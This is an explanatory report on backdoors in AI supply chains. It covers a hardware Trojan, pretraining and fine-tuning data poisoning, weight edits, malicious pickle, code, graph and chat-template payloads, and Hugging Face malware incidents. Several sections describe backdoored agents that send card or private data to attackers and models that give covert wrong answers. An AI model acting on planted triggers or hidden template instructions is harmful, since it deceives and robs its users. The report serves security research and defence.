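Yang and colleagues had real chips made because no simulator could show the whole attack. Digital simulators ignore stored charge, and simulators that include it are too slow for a whole processor. Their chip measured 2.1 square millimetres and contained the OR1200, an open-source processor. They reported that the Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The trigger alone measured about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or roughly six millionths of the chip's area.

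The chips contained two versions of the attack, one with a single trigger and one that needed two. Both worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. The team also ran five ordinary benchmark programs at the same temperatures, and none set off either version. The trigger used an estimated half a microwatt at peak activity, while the processor's consumption varied by several thousand microwatts from one benchmark to another.

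Measuring power, heat or timing would therefore be unlikely to reveal A2. Some of these methods compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean. If the Trojan is in the masks, every chip made from them has it, and the buyer may have no clean chip to compare. Yang and colleagues suggest using trusted circuits to monitor the processor for forbidden behaviour while it runs. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) later proposed a detector on the chip.

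The experiment leaves some of the attacker's work untested. The team had produced the layout and knew which wire was which, whereas a dishonest factory would have to work this out from the drawing, which the team argue is possible with existing tools. They also expect the attack to be easier to build and harder to find in the more complex processors of ordinary computers, but they didn't test this. The five benchmarks are also a small sample of the software a processor might run over its lifetime.

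A2 is a demonstration by researchers who sabotaged their own chips, whereas strangers put Keenadu and the XZ backdoor into products that people used. Communications of the ACM described hardware Trojans as a theoretical danger until A2 appeared. The paper proves that a factory could add one but doesn't show that any factory has. A real case would be hard to confirm, because investigators would have to strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope, and the malicious gate would look almost the same as the 100,000 gates around it.

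## How does a payload get into a model's weights?

An attacker can plant a payload in a model's weights by changing the training data or by changing the weights themselves. Pretraining, the first stage, which produces a base model, takes much of its data from the public web, so anyone who publishes web pages has some chance of contributing to it. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, though developers often get it from outside contractors. To change the weights directly, the attacker needs a copy of the model. Anybody can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, then alter it and upload the result, but getting at a closed commercial model requires working inside the company or breaking in.

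### Why a model learns a rare trigger so cheaply

*BadNets* (Gu et al.) planted its stop-sign backdoor by poisoning the training data, and later attacks on language models do the same with text instead of photographs.

The gap that training tries to shrink is called the loss, written ℓ for a single example. Call the clean examples (x, y) and the poisoned ones (x′, y′), where x′ contains the trigger and y′ is the attacker's answer. If f is the model, θ its weights and n the total number of examples, training looks for the θ that gives the lowest value of

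L(θ) = (1/n) × [ Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x′; θ), y′) ].

The first sum covers the clean examples and the second covers the poisoned ones. The training algorithm cannot distinguish between the two kinds of example, so it lowers both sums.

Training can usually lower both sums at once because they concern different inputs. In a simple case, a single layer has one input that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so only poisoned examples change the trigger's weight. Its input is 0 in clean examples. For the same reason, this weight has no effect on ordinary inputs, however large it grows.

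A real language model represents a trigger phrase with many numbers that it also uses to represent other text, so the separation between the trigger and other text is only approximate. When Souly and colleagues kept training backdoored models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened.

The small share of poisoned examples in a dataset matters less than one might expect, because training adjusts the weights after each batch of data. One poisoned document makes up about half a percent of a 192-document batch, whether the dataset holds a million documents or a billion. If the batch size stays the same, a larger dataset only adds more batches without poison.

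*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how poisoning affects perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative rise in perplexity is roughly C × ε^a, where C and a are fitted constants that change during training. A very small poisoned share therefore raises perplexity very little. The study didn't test whether any backdoor worked.

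### Poisoned pretraining data

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be well protected, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, however much text the model trains on.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best amount of data for a model's size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

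The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the team gave it the openings of unfamiliar documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

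The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The amount of clean text made almost no difference, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with the growing datasets and shows how many documents an attacker would need to supply 0.1% of the data.

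| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A model with 520 billion parameters would have an estimated training dataset of 11 trillion tokens. In a dataset that size, 250 documents would make up about one token in 26 million, and it would take 6.5 million documents to reach 0.1%. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough at that size, but the result attracted attention because 250 is so much smaller than 6.5 million.

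A second experiment tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The team continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Across these shares, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when a single batch contained many of them. The team suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, and that packing the same examples into fewer batches gives it fewer adjustments.

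It is still uncertain why clean data dilutes the poison so little. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may roughly cancel the effect of the extra clean text. They conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant documents but the attacker does not need to plant more. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one typical pretraining dataset, which is far more text than 250 documents contain.

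### What the 250-document result leaves open

Gibberish is about the simplest payload possible. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it in a base model without further training. Gibberish would disrupt a service, but an attacker who wants to steal data needs the model to do something specific and useful. The team also didn't put their poisoned base models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and other stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

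A result that holds up to 13 billion parameters also may not hold for models many times larger. No replication above that size appears to have come out by November 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues used smaller models and a harder payload. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. They poisoned only the pretraining data.

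The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a document that looked like a change log or a forum answer. When poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of single attempts. With poison that imitated conversations between a user and an agent, the 32-attempt rate was only 3.2%. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

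The attack also worked better on larger models. Over 32 attempts, the success rates for the two smaller sizes were 13.1% and 51.9%. However, results varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the middle-sized model.

This answers part of the question about post-training, but with a much larger poison budget, since a share of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The agent then produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single run. Its trigger was a rare string, which was much weaker than the file paths at every poison level where the team compared them. Still, the result suggests that the number of documents needed depends heavily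 on the payload, and that 250 is not a general threshold.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues repeated their test at the fine-tuning stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to the weights.

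Fine-tuning can plant a payload with very few poisoned examples. Digital Trends describes an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to use JavaScript conventions other than those its users asked for. She then trained it to write vulnerable code, and after ten poisoned examples it reliably produced code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the machine that runs it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

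The ten examples here can't be compared directly with the 250 documents in pretraining, because Paxton-Fear started with a finished model that could already write code, including bad code. The examples only had to change which kind it wrote, and there was no later training that could have weakened the result. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report on the experiment, describes hidden behaviours that appear only under specific conditions. Digital Trends doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so the experiment is better evidence of how cheap an attack can be than of how often it works.

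### Backdoors from harmless-looking data

In all these attacks, a reviewer who read the right training example could see that something was wrong with it. Betley and colleagues showed that this isn't always so. Their paper's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), describes an experiment in which they fine-tuned a model to use outdated species names when answering questions about birds. When asked about other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

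The same effect can carry a payload. The researchers wrote 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which was harmful or identified him. A model fine-tuned on them took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on many other subjects. In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was the one in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. Neither the trigger nor the behaviour was in the fine-tuning data, and the model worked out both from what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

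A filter that checks one example at a time would find little in such a dataset. Checking the poisoned examples as a group may not be enough either, because their effect can depend on the clean data around them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 600 outdated bird names, with the same user name in every question as the trigger. After this training alone, the model showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions containing that name. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, with other user names and modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, but it stayed low for other names. A language model judged the answers, and the team found it lenient, but leniency alone would not explain such a large difference between names.

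A BadNets-style experiment with handwritten digits gave a similar result. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all as 7, and fine-tuned a small network on them together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch always worked well on new images of 0 to 4, but it made the network answer 7 for only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%. The extra data therefore helped the patch work on the other digits only if it resembled the poisoned images.

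Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model that has two features, the task (naming a bird, for instance) and the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so either could account for the unusual behaviour. Training favours small changes to the weights, and the task is the stronger feature, so a small change to its weight is enough. The model therefore ties the behaviour to the task and ignores the trigger. A clean example contains the task without the behaviour, which rules out that explanation and leaves the trigger. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger occurs in an unrelated question is

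S = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists changes to the task's weight and the trigger's weight, respectively. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values, S is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%.

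The formula matches the general shape of several of their results, but it does not explain why some models learn the behaviour from a large enough number of poisoned examples alone. The experiments also used only small models and fine-tuning. In other studies, clean data made little difference or weakened the poison. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to produce a general backdoor. Souly and colleagues' result is therefore one pattern among several. Their fine-tuning data also happened to contain the kind of contrast Clarke and colleagues describe, because every harmful request with a trigger had a counterpart without one.

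A developer could even create a backdoor this way by accident. Some developers use inoculation prompts, which openly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it when the prompt is absent. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at simple tasks, all under such a prompt. With the prompt present, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. When they made those examples only a fifth of the data and the rest clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. With the normal prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before the training.

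### Editing the weights and releasing an altered model

An attacker with a copy of the weights can do without poisoned data and change the numbers directly. The principle is easiest to see in a single layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Suppose the attacker adds a second matrix, made from two lists of numbers u and v, so that the layer's output becomes

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v · x).

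The term v · x measures how closely the input matches the pattern v. If the attacker chooses a v that matches the trigger but almost nothing else, v · x is close to zero for ordinary inputs and the output hardly changes. When the trigger appears, v · x is large and the layer adds u, which the attacker chose to push later layers towards the planted behaviour. The edited matrix has the same shape as the original, so an inspector would see no extra part in the model.

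In practice no pattern is perfectly separate from ordinary text, and later layers can weaken or distort the added signal, so the attacker has to test the edited model and may need several attempts. Researchers also make such small edits for legitimate purposes, such as correcting a single fact.

Someone who plans to publish the altered model can combine editing with fine-tuning. They can use as many poisoned examples as they like, measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy, and upload the model only when they are satisfied with both. An attacker who poisons web pages has none of this control, has to get documents past filters and guess how a developer will train, and may never learn whether the documents entered a dataset.

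Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for coding agents can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. Altering a checkpoint leaves the original developer's file clean, so the payload reaches only people who download the altered checkpoint or something derived from it. A model package can also contain ordinary malware, but a payload in the weights works without it.

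### Has anyone found a weight-level backdoor in a public model?

In all the experiments above, researchers planted the behaviours themselves. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) states that there is "no public evidence" that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep doesn't cite a survey of models, but it sells security tools and was arguing that the danger is serious, so it had strong reason to mention any confirmed case it knew of. Its statement doesn't cover the many models that few people use.

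The strength of this absence as evidence depends on how likely anyone would be to notice a payload. Suppose, for illustration, that a popular model has a 10% chance of containing one. If inspectors would find nine payloads out of ten, finding none lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would find one in twenty, it lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

The second case is closer to the truth for weights. Semgrep points out that an analyst can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, but nobody can yet do this with a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the company's research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

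Even a suspicious behaviour would be hard to confirm as a payload. An investigator who found the script in XZ Utils could read it and see its purpose. A model that writes insecure code in certain situations might have a payload, or it might have learned from bad examples that nobody planted. Developers also deliberately train models to refuse some requests, and Semgrep notes that one user may consider a behaviour poisoning while another considers it proper alignment.

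The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against crude payloads than against targeted ones. A widely used model that misbehaved often would attract complaints, as ChatGPT's goblins did. A backdoor aimed at one company, with a trigger that occurs only on that company's machines, could stay in a popular model for years without any other user seeing it.

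## What else in a model package can carry a payload?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in the weights of a widely used model, but people have uploaded working malware in other parts of model packages. A package on Hugging Face is a repository, a folder that holds the weights and the other files needed to run them. Some formats combine most of these files into one. The best known is GGUF, which people mainly use to run models on their own computers.

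| Part of the package | Purpose | When it takes effect | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serialised Python objects | Rebuild the model in memory | On loading | Pickle files, including many PyTorch files |
| Python code | Defines the model's structure or starts it | On loading, and often during use and training | Any repository that includes Python files |
| Configuration | Gives sizes and settings, and can name Python code to load | On loading | All formats |
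| Tokenizer | Turns text into tokens and back | On every message | Inside a GGUF file, or in separate files |
| Chat template | Builds the text the model reads | Before every reply | Inside a GGUF file, or in a separate file |
| Computation graph | Lists the operations that turn an input into an output | On every input | ONNX and TensorRT files |
| Unused bytes | None | Only if another program reads them | After the weights in a GGUF file |

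An altered tokenizer could change what a model reads, but none of the attacks below used one.

### Files that run code on loading

PyTorch, a popular library for training models, saves them with pickle, Python's built-in method of writing objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding each object, and these instructions can call Python functions. An attacker who writes the file can choose a function that runs a command on the computer while the file is loading, before anybody has used the model.

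Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such models that the security company ReversingLabs discovered. They opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner missed them, probably because the attacker had compressed the files in an unusual format. The attacker had also deliberately broken the instructions partway through. The scanner reported an error at the break but did not flag the dangerous function calls before it, which Python would already have run. Hugging Face removed the models, which had apparently been online for more than eight months, and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a campaign.

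An undated personal web page, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, describes a similar file that passed every scanner on Hugging Face. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, about 30,000 times smaller than the language model it was disguised as.

The safetensors format prevents this attack. A safetensors file holds only tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and a header with each tensor's name, shape and position. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no functions to call. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the loader also rejects a file if the tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append anything.

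However, the safetensors format doesn't restrict the values of the weights, so a file can contain a learned backdoor. It can also contain ordinary malware written into the last digits of the weights, a method researchers demonstrated in 2021. Another program has to extract and run that malware. The chat template, the configuration and any Python code are in separate files, which the safetensors loader doesn't check.

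### Python code shipped with a model

Some new models have structures that standard libraries don't support, so their developers publish Python code along with the weights. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. They also cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories on five platforms whose model code runs automatically.

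Li and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with this code if a company fine-tuned the model on private data, on a machine with no network connection. The malicious code runs as part of the model during training:

1. It searches the training text for patterns typical of passwords and access keys.
2. For each secret it finds, it creates an extra training example that pairs a numbered query with the secret.
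3. It trains the model on these examples without adding their loss to the figure the company sees. It does this with an extra term whose value is always zero but which still changes the weights.
4. After the company puts the finished model online, the attacker sends the numbered queries and reads the secrets in the replies. A check code in each reply shows whether the model has invented the answer.

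On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the attack recovered secrets character for character more than 98% of the time. It works only if the company runs the attacker's code and lets outsiders query the result.

A much cruder attack took place in May 2026. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer, which sells security tools for AI models, describes a fake version from another account. The fake repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to start the model with a script included in the repository.

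The script printed fake training output and fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the payload on the website without altering the repository, so checking the repository's files would not have revealed the change.

The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names following two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its rules and removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a second account with a nearly identical script. It does not report how many computers were infected.

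In the Privacy Filter case, users started the malicious script themselves. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which developers use to run image-generation models, has a setting that blocks a repository's own code unless the user allows it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security company Zafran found three serious flaws in this protection, all caused by the library checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another.

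In one case, if the user had not named any custom code, the loader filled in a default file name. It then ran any file with that name in the repository, even though the check had not looked for one. In another case, an attacker could change the configuration between the check and the loading, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models.

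### A backdoor in the computation graph

A computation graph records each operation a model performs and where its result goes next. Formats such as ONNX and TensorRT store the graph with the weights, so a device can run the model without Python code. A graph can include a condition, which an attacker can use to build a backdoor. Many people still consider these formats safe because loading them doesn't run arbitrary Python.

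Someone who downloads a finished graph may never inspect it, and so may miss the extra parts that a user who had specified the model's architecture would notice.

Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, tested such an attack for HiddenLayer on a small model that decides whether a camera image shows a person. They added a branch that checks one corner of the image for a red square and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with "no person". Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 76.77%, and the backdoor worked on every image with the square that they tested.

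The team converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, and the backdoor still worked. A converter has to reproduce every operation in the graph, including those in the attacker's branch.

Fine-tuning on clean data did not weaken the backdoor either, because fine-tuning changes weights and the added branch has none. The researchers also planted a backdoor in the same model with poisoned training data. It responded to 73.82% of triggered images before clean fine-tuning and 35.68% after. Ring and Divyanshu say this backdoor lost more than half its effect, but the original clean model scored 36.16% on the same test, so fine-tuning had effectively erased the backdoor.

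A company that sells a scanner for such backdoors ran this test on one small image model. But the reason the branch survives conversion doesn't depend on the model's size.

### How a chat template hides an instruction

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the assistant or the system. System messages contain the operator's instructions, and models learn to give them priority. The chat template joins the messages into one text and adds markers that show where each begins and ends. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops.

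An attacker can add a condition to the template. Write T(m) for the text that the clean template makes from a conversation m, and π for the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ then follows the rule

- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger;
- T′(m) = T(m), if it does not.

The template puts the instruction at the start of the text, in the position of a system message. The user sees only their own message and the reply, because the chat window doesn't show the text that the template builds. The model receives nothing that distinguishes the instruction from one its operator wrote.

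This is the same kind of conditional rule as a learned backdoor, but here the rule is in readable code and the weights are unchanged.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested such backdoors on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. An attacker would download a GGUF file, add fewer than ten lines to its template and upload it again, without training the model.

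In the first task, the models answered factual questions, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The team tested each model with the clean and the altered template, and with and without the trigger, an ordinary polite phrase. They asked 500 questions in each of the four conditions. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, but 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone made little difference.

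| Model | Accuracy with clean template, no trigger | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers sounded normal. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the triggered template answered "medicine" instead of "the priesthood". The largest Llama and Qwen 2.5 models gave almost no correct answers, probably because they follow instructions well, though Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have proved this.

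In the second task, the models had a hidden instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, they included it in about 90% of triggered trials when the address was visible, 81% when it had to be in a hidden comment and 67% when it had to be in code form. They never included it in the other conditions.

The researchers ran most of these tests on llama.cpp, an inference engine (a program that loads and runs models). They repeated the tests on three of the models with three other engines, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. Each engine applies the template before the model runs, so the model receives the same altered text from all of them.

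### Templates that take over agents

An AI agent can act on the hidden instruction, for example by running code or filling in forms. Fogel and colleagues tested a shopping agent in a fake shop with fake card data, using a trigger that matched the payment page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the payment page.

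They also ran three models on two standard tests of agent security. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of triggered trials with Mistral 8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS 20B and 19.2% with Qwen 3 8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen often reached its token limit before it acted, so its lower rate doesn't show that it detected the attack.

Defences against prompt injection gave little protection. They mark or filter text from users, web pages and tools, but the template puts its instruction among the system messages. On Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral 8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

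Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans did not flag them. When the team reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said that users were responsible for the models they downloaded.

### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

Seventeen months later, somebody used altered templates in real attacks. Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan examined 572,184 chat templates. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, and these models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

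The account Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. A GGUF header gives the position of every tensor, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those positions, so the extra bytes had no effect on the model. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, which would hide it from a scanner that checks only the end of a file. In the other, the attacker had compressed the trojan so that it no longer looked like a program.

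Both templates were clean at first. On 26 November, the attacker replaced them with versions that contained an instruction to begin every reply with a command. A user who ran the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. Anyone who downloaded a model before that date has the trojan on their disk but not the template that activates it. Only the templates were clean at first, although some reports, such as 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, say that the files were.

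The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack could work only if the model followed that instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

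Unlike most triggers, the timdedid phrase would occur in many ordinary conversations, but a user whose model had no command-line access might see nothing unusual.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says nobody knows how many computers were infected. Malspark's headline says the models "reached 2400+ victims", but the evidence doesn't support that number. Düzgün's own text explains that one person can download a file several times. Many people who downloaded a model may never have run it, and loading it was not enough to infect a computer.

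KIberblick, a German site, provides the best independent check. On 29 November it queried Hugging Face's records and found that the platform had disabled all five repositories. It also found a copy of one timdedid model still available on Ollama's site, with a hash that matched the malicious file. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaking its content policy, and that downloads had reached 2,807. These checks support the main findings but do not independently confirm Düzgün's analysis of the trojan.

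Five models in more than three million is a tiny share, but the scan covered only certain kinds of payload, in models that were online that day. It would have missed the fake Privacy Filter, which Hugging Face had removed in May, and any learned backdoor in a model's weights.

### Which payloads are cheap to find and remove

Unused bytes are the easiest to remove. The header of a GGUF file shows where the weights end, so a simple program can find and delete anything after that point. Removing these bytes doesn't change the model, because no inference engine reads them. Düzgün has published a free tool that does this and also checks the template. KIberblick had not tested it and advised users to read its code before using it.

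A chat template is also easy to check, since it is a short text that a user can compare line by line with the original developer's version. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 different templates, few enough for a platform to review them all. However, many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. An attacker can also disguise the added condition. A simpler defence is to ignore the bundled template and load a trusted copy, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

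A user can avoid pickle files by choosing a safetensors version. If there is none, somebody has to convert the pickle file, preferably on an isolated machine, since an ordinary conversion loads the file and runs any code in it.

Python code is easy to remove if a standard library already supports the model. Otherwise someone has to read it, and Li and colleagues report that their malicious code evaded the code audits they tried. Anyone who draws a computation graph can see an extra branch, but deleting the branch means reconnecting the operations around it. A developer who trusts the weights can instead load them into a clean definition of the network and export a new graph.

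All these repairs leave the weights unchanged, including any backdoor the model has learned.

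## Does a payload survive when others adapt the model?

People often adapt an open-weight model before they use it. They fine-tune it on their own data, compress it to fit a smaller machine or merge it with another model, all of which change its weights. Ordinary backdoors often fade during fine-tuning, but an attacker who plans for it can make a backdoor that survives, or one that works only after somebody fine-tunes the model.

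### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

Training calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simple layer described earlier, clean examples give the trigger's weight a gradient of zero, so a user could fine-tune on a million of them without changing it.

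A real model uses many of the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary text, so clean training does disturb the backdoor. Write G_c for the gradient on the user's clean data. Write G_b for the gradient of the backdoor's own loss, which is low when a triggered model does what the attacker wants. One small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η × ‖G_b‖ × ‖G_c‖ × cos φ,

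where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a gradient and φ is the angle between the two. If the user's task and the backdoor depend on different weights, the gradients are at right angles, cos φ is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If cos φ is negative, every step weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the user's own training strengthens it.

Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to erase a backdoor when the new task relies on the same weights as the backdoor and training moves them in the opposite direction. Small disturbances add up over long training, and Souly and colleagues saw their backdoors weaken slowly in this way. Large updates can move the weights too far for the formula, which holds only for small steps. Clean data may also happen to pair the trigger with normal answers, which teaches the model to ignore it.

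### Agents that still leak data after clean fine-tuning

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested backdoors in AI agents. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the agent sent the user's private data to an outside server and then carried on with its task. The team studied three threat models, or ways for an attacker to get in:

- **Poisoned data.** The attacker supplies some of the recorded demonstrations on which a developer fine-tunes an agent.
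- **Poisoned base model.** The attacker releases a model with a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **Poisoned environment.** The attacker controls a web page or tool that a teacher agent uses while recording demonstrations for a smaller student. Hidden instructions make the teacher perform the malicious action, and the recording goes into the student's training data.

They used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to help simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In the 165-task subset of WebArena they used, it navigates websites. The main models had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

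Planting the backdoor took little data. On τ-Bench, adding 100 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97.13%, while 80 gave 1.02% and 40 had no effect. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples gave a rate of 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

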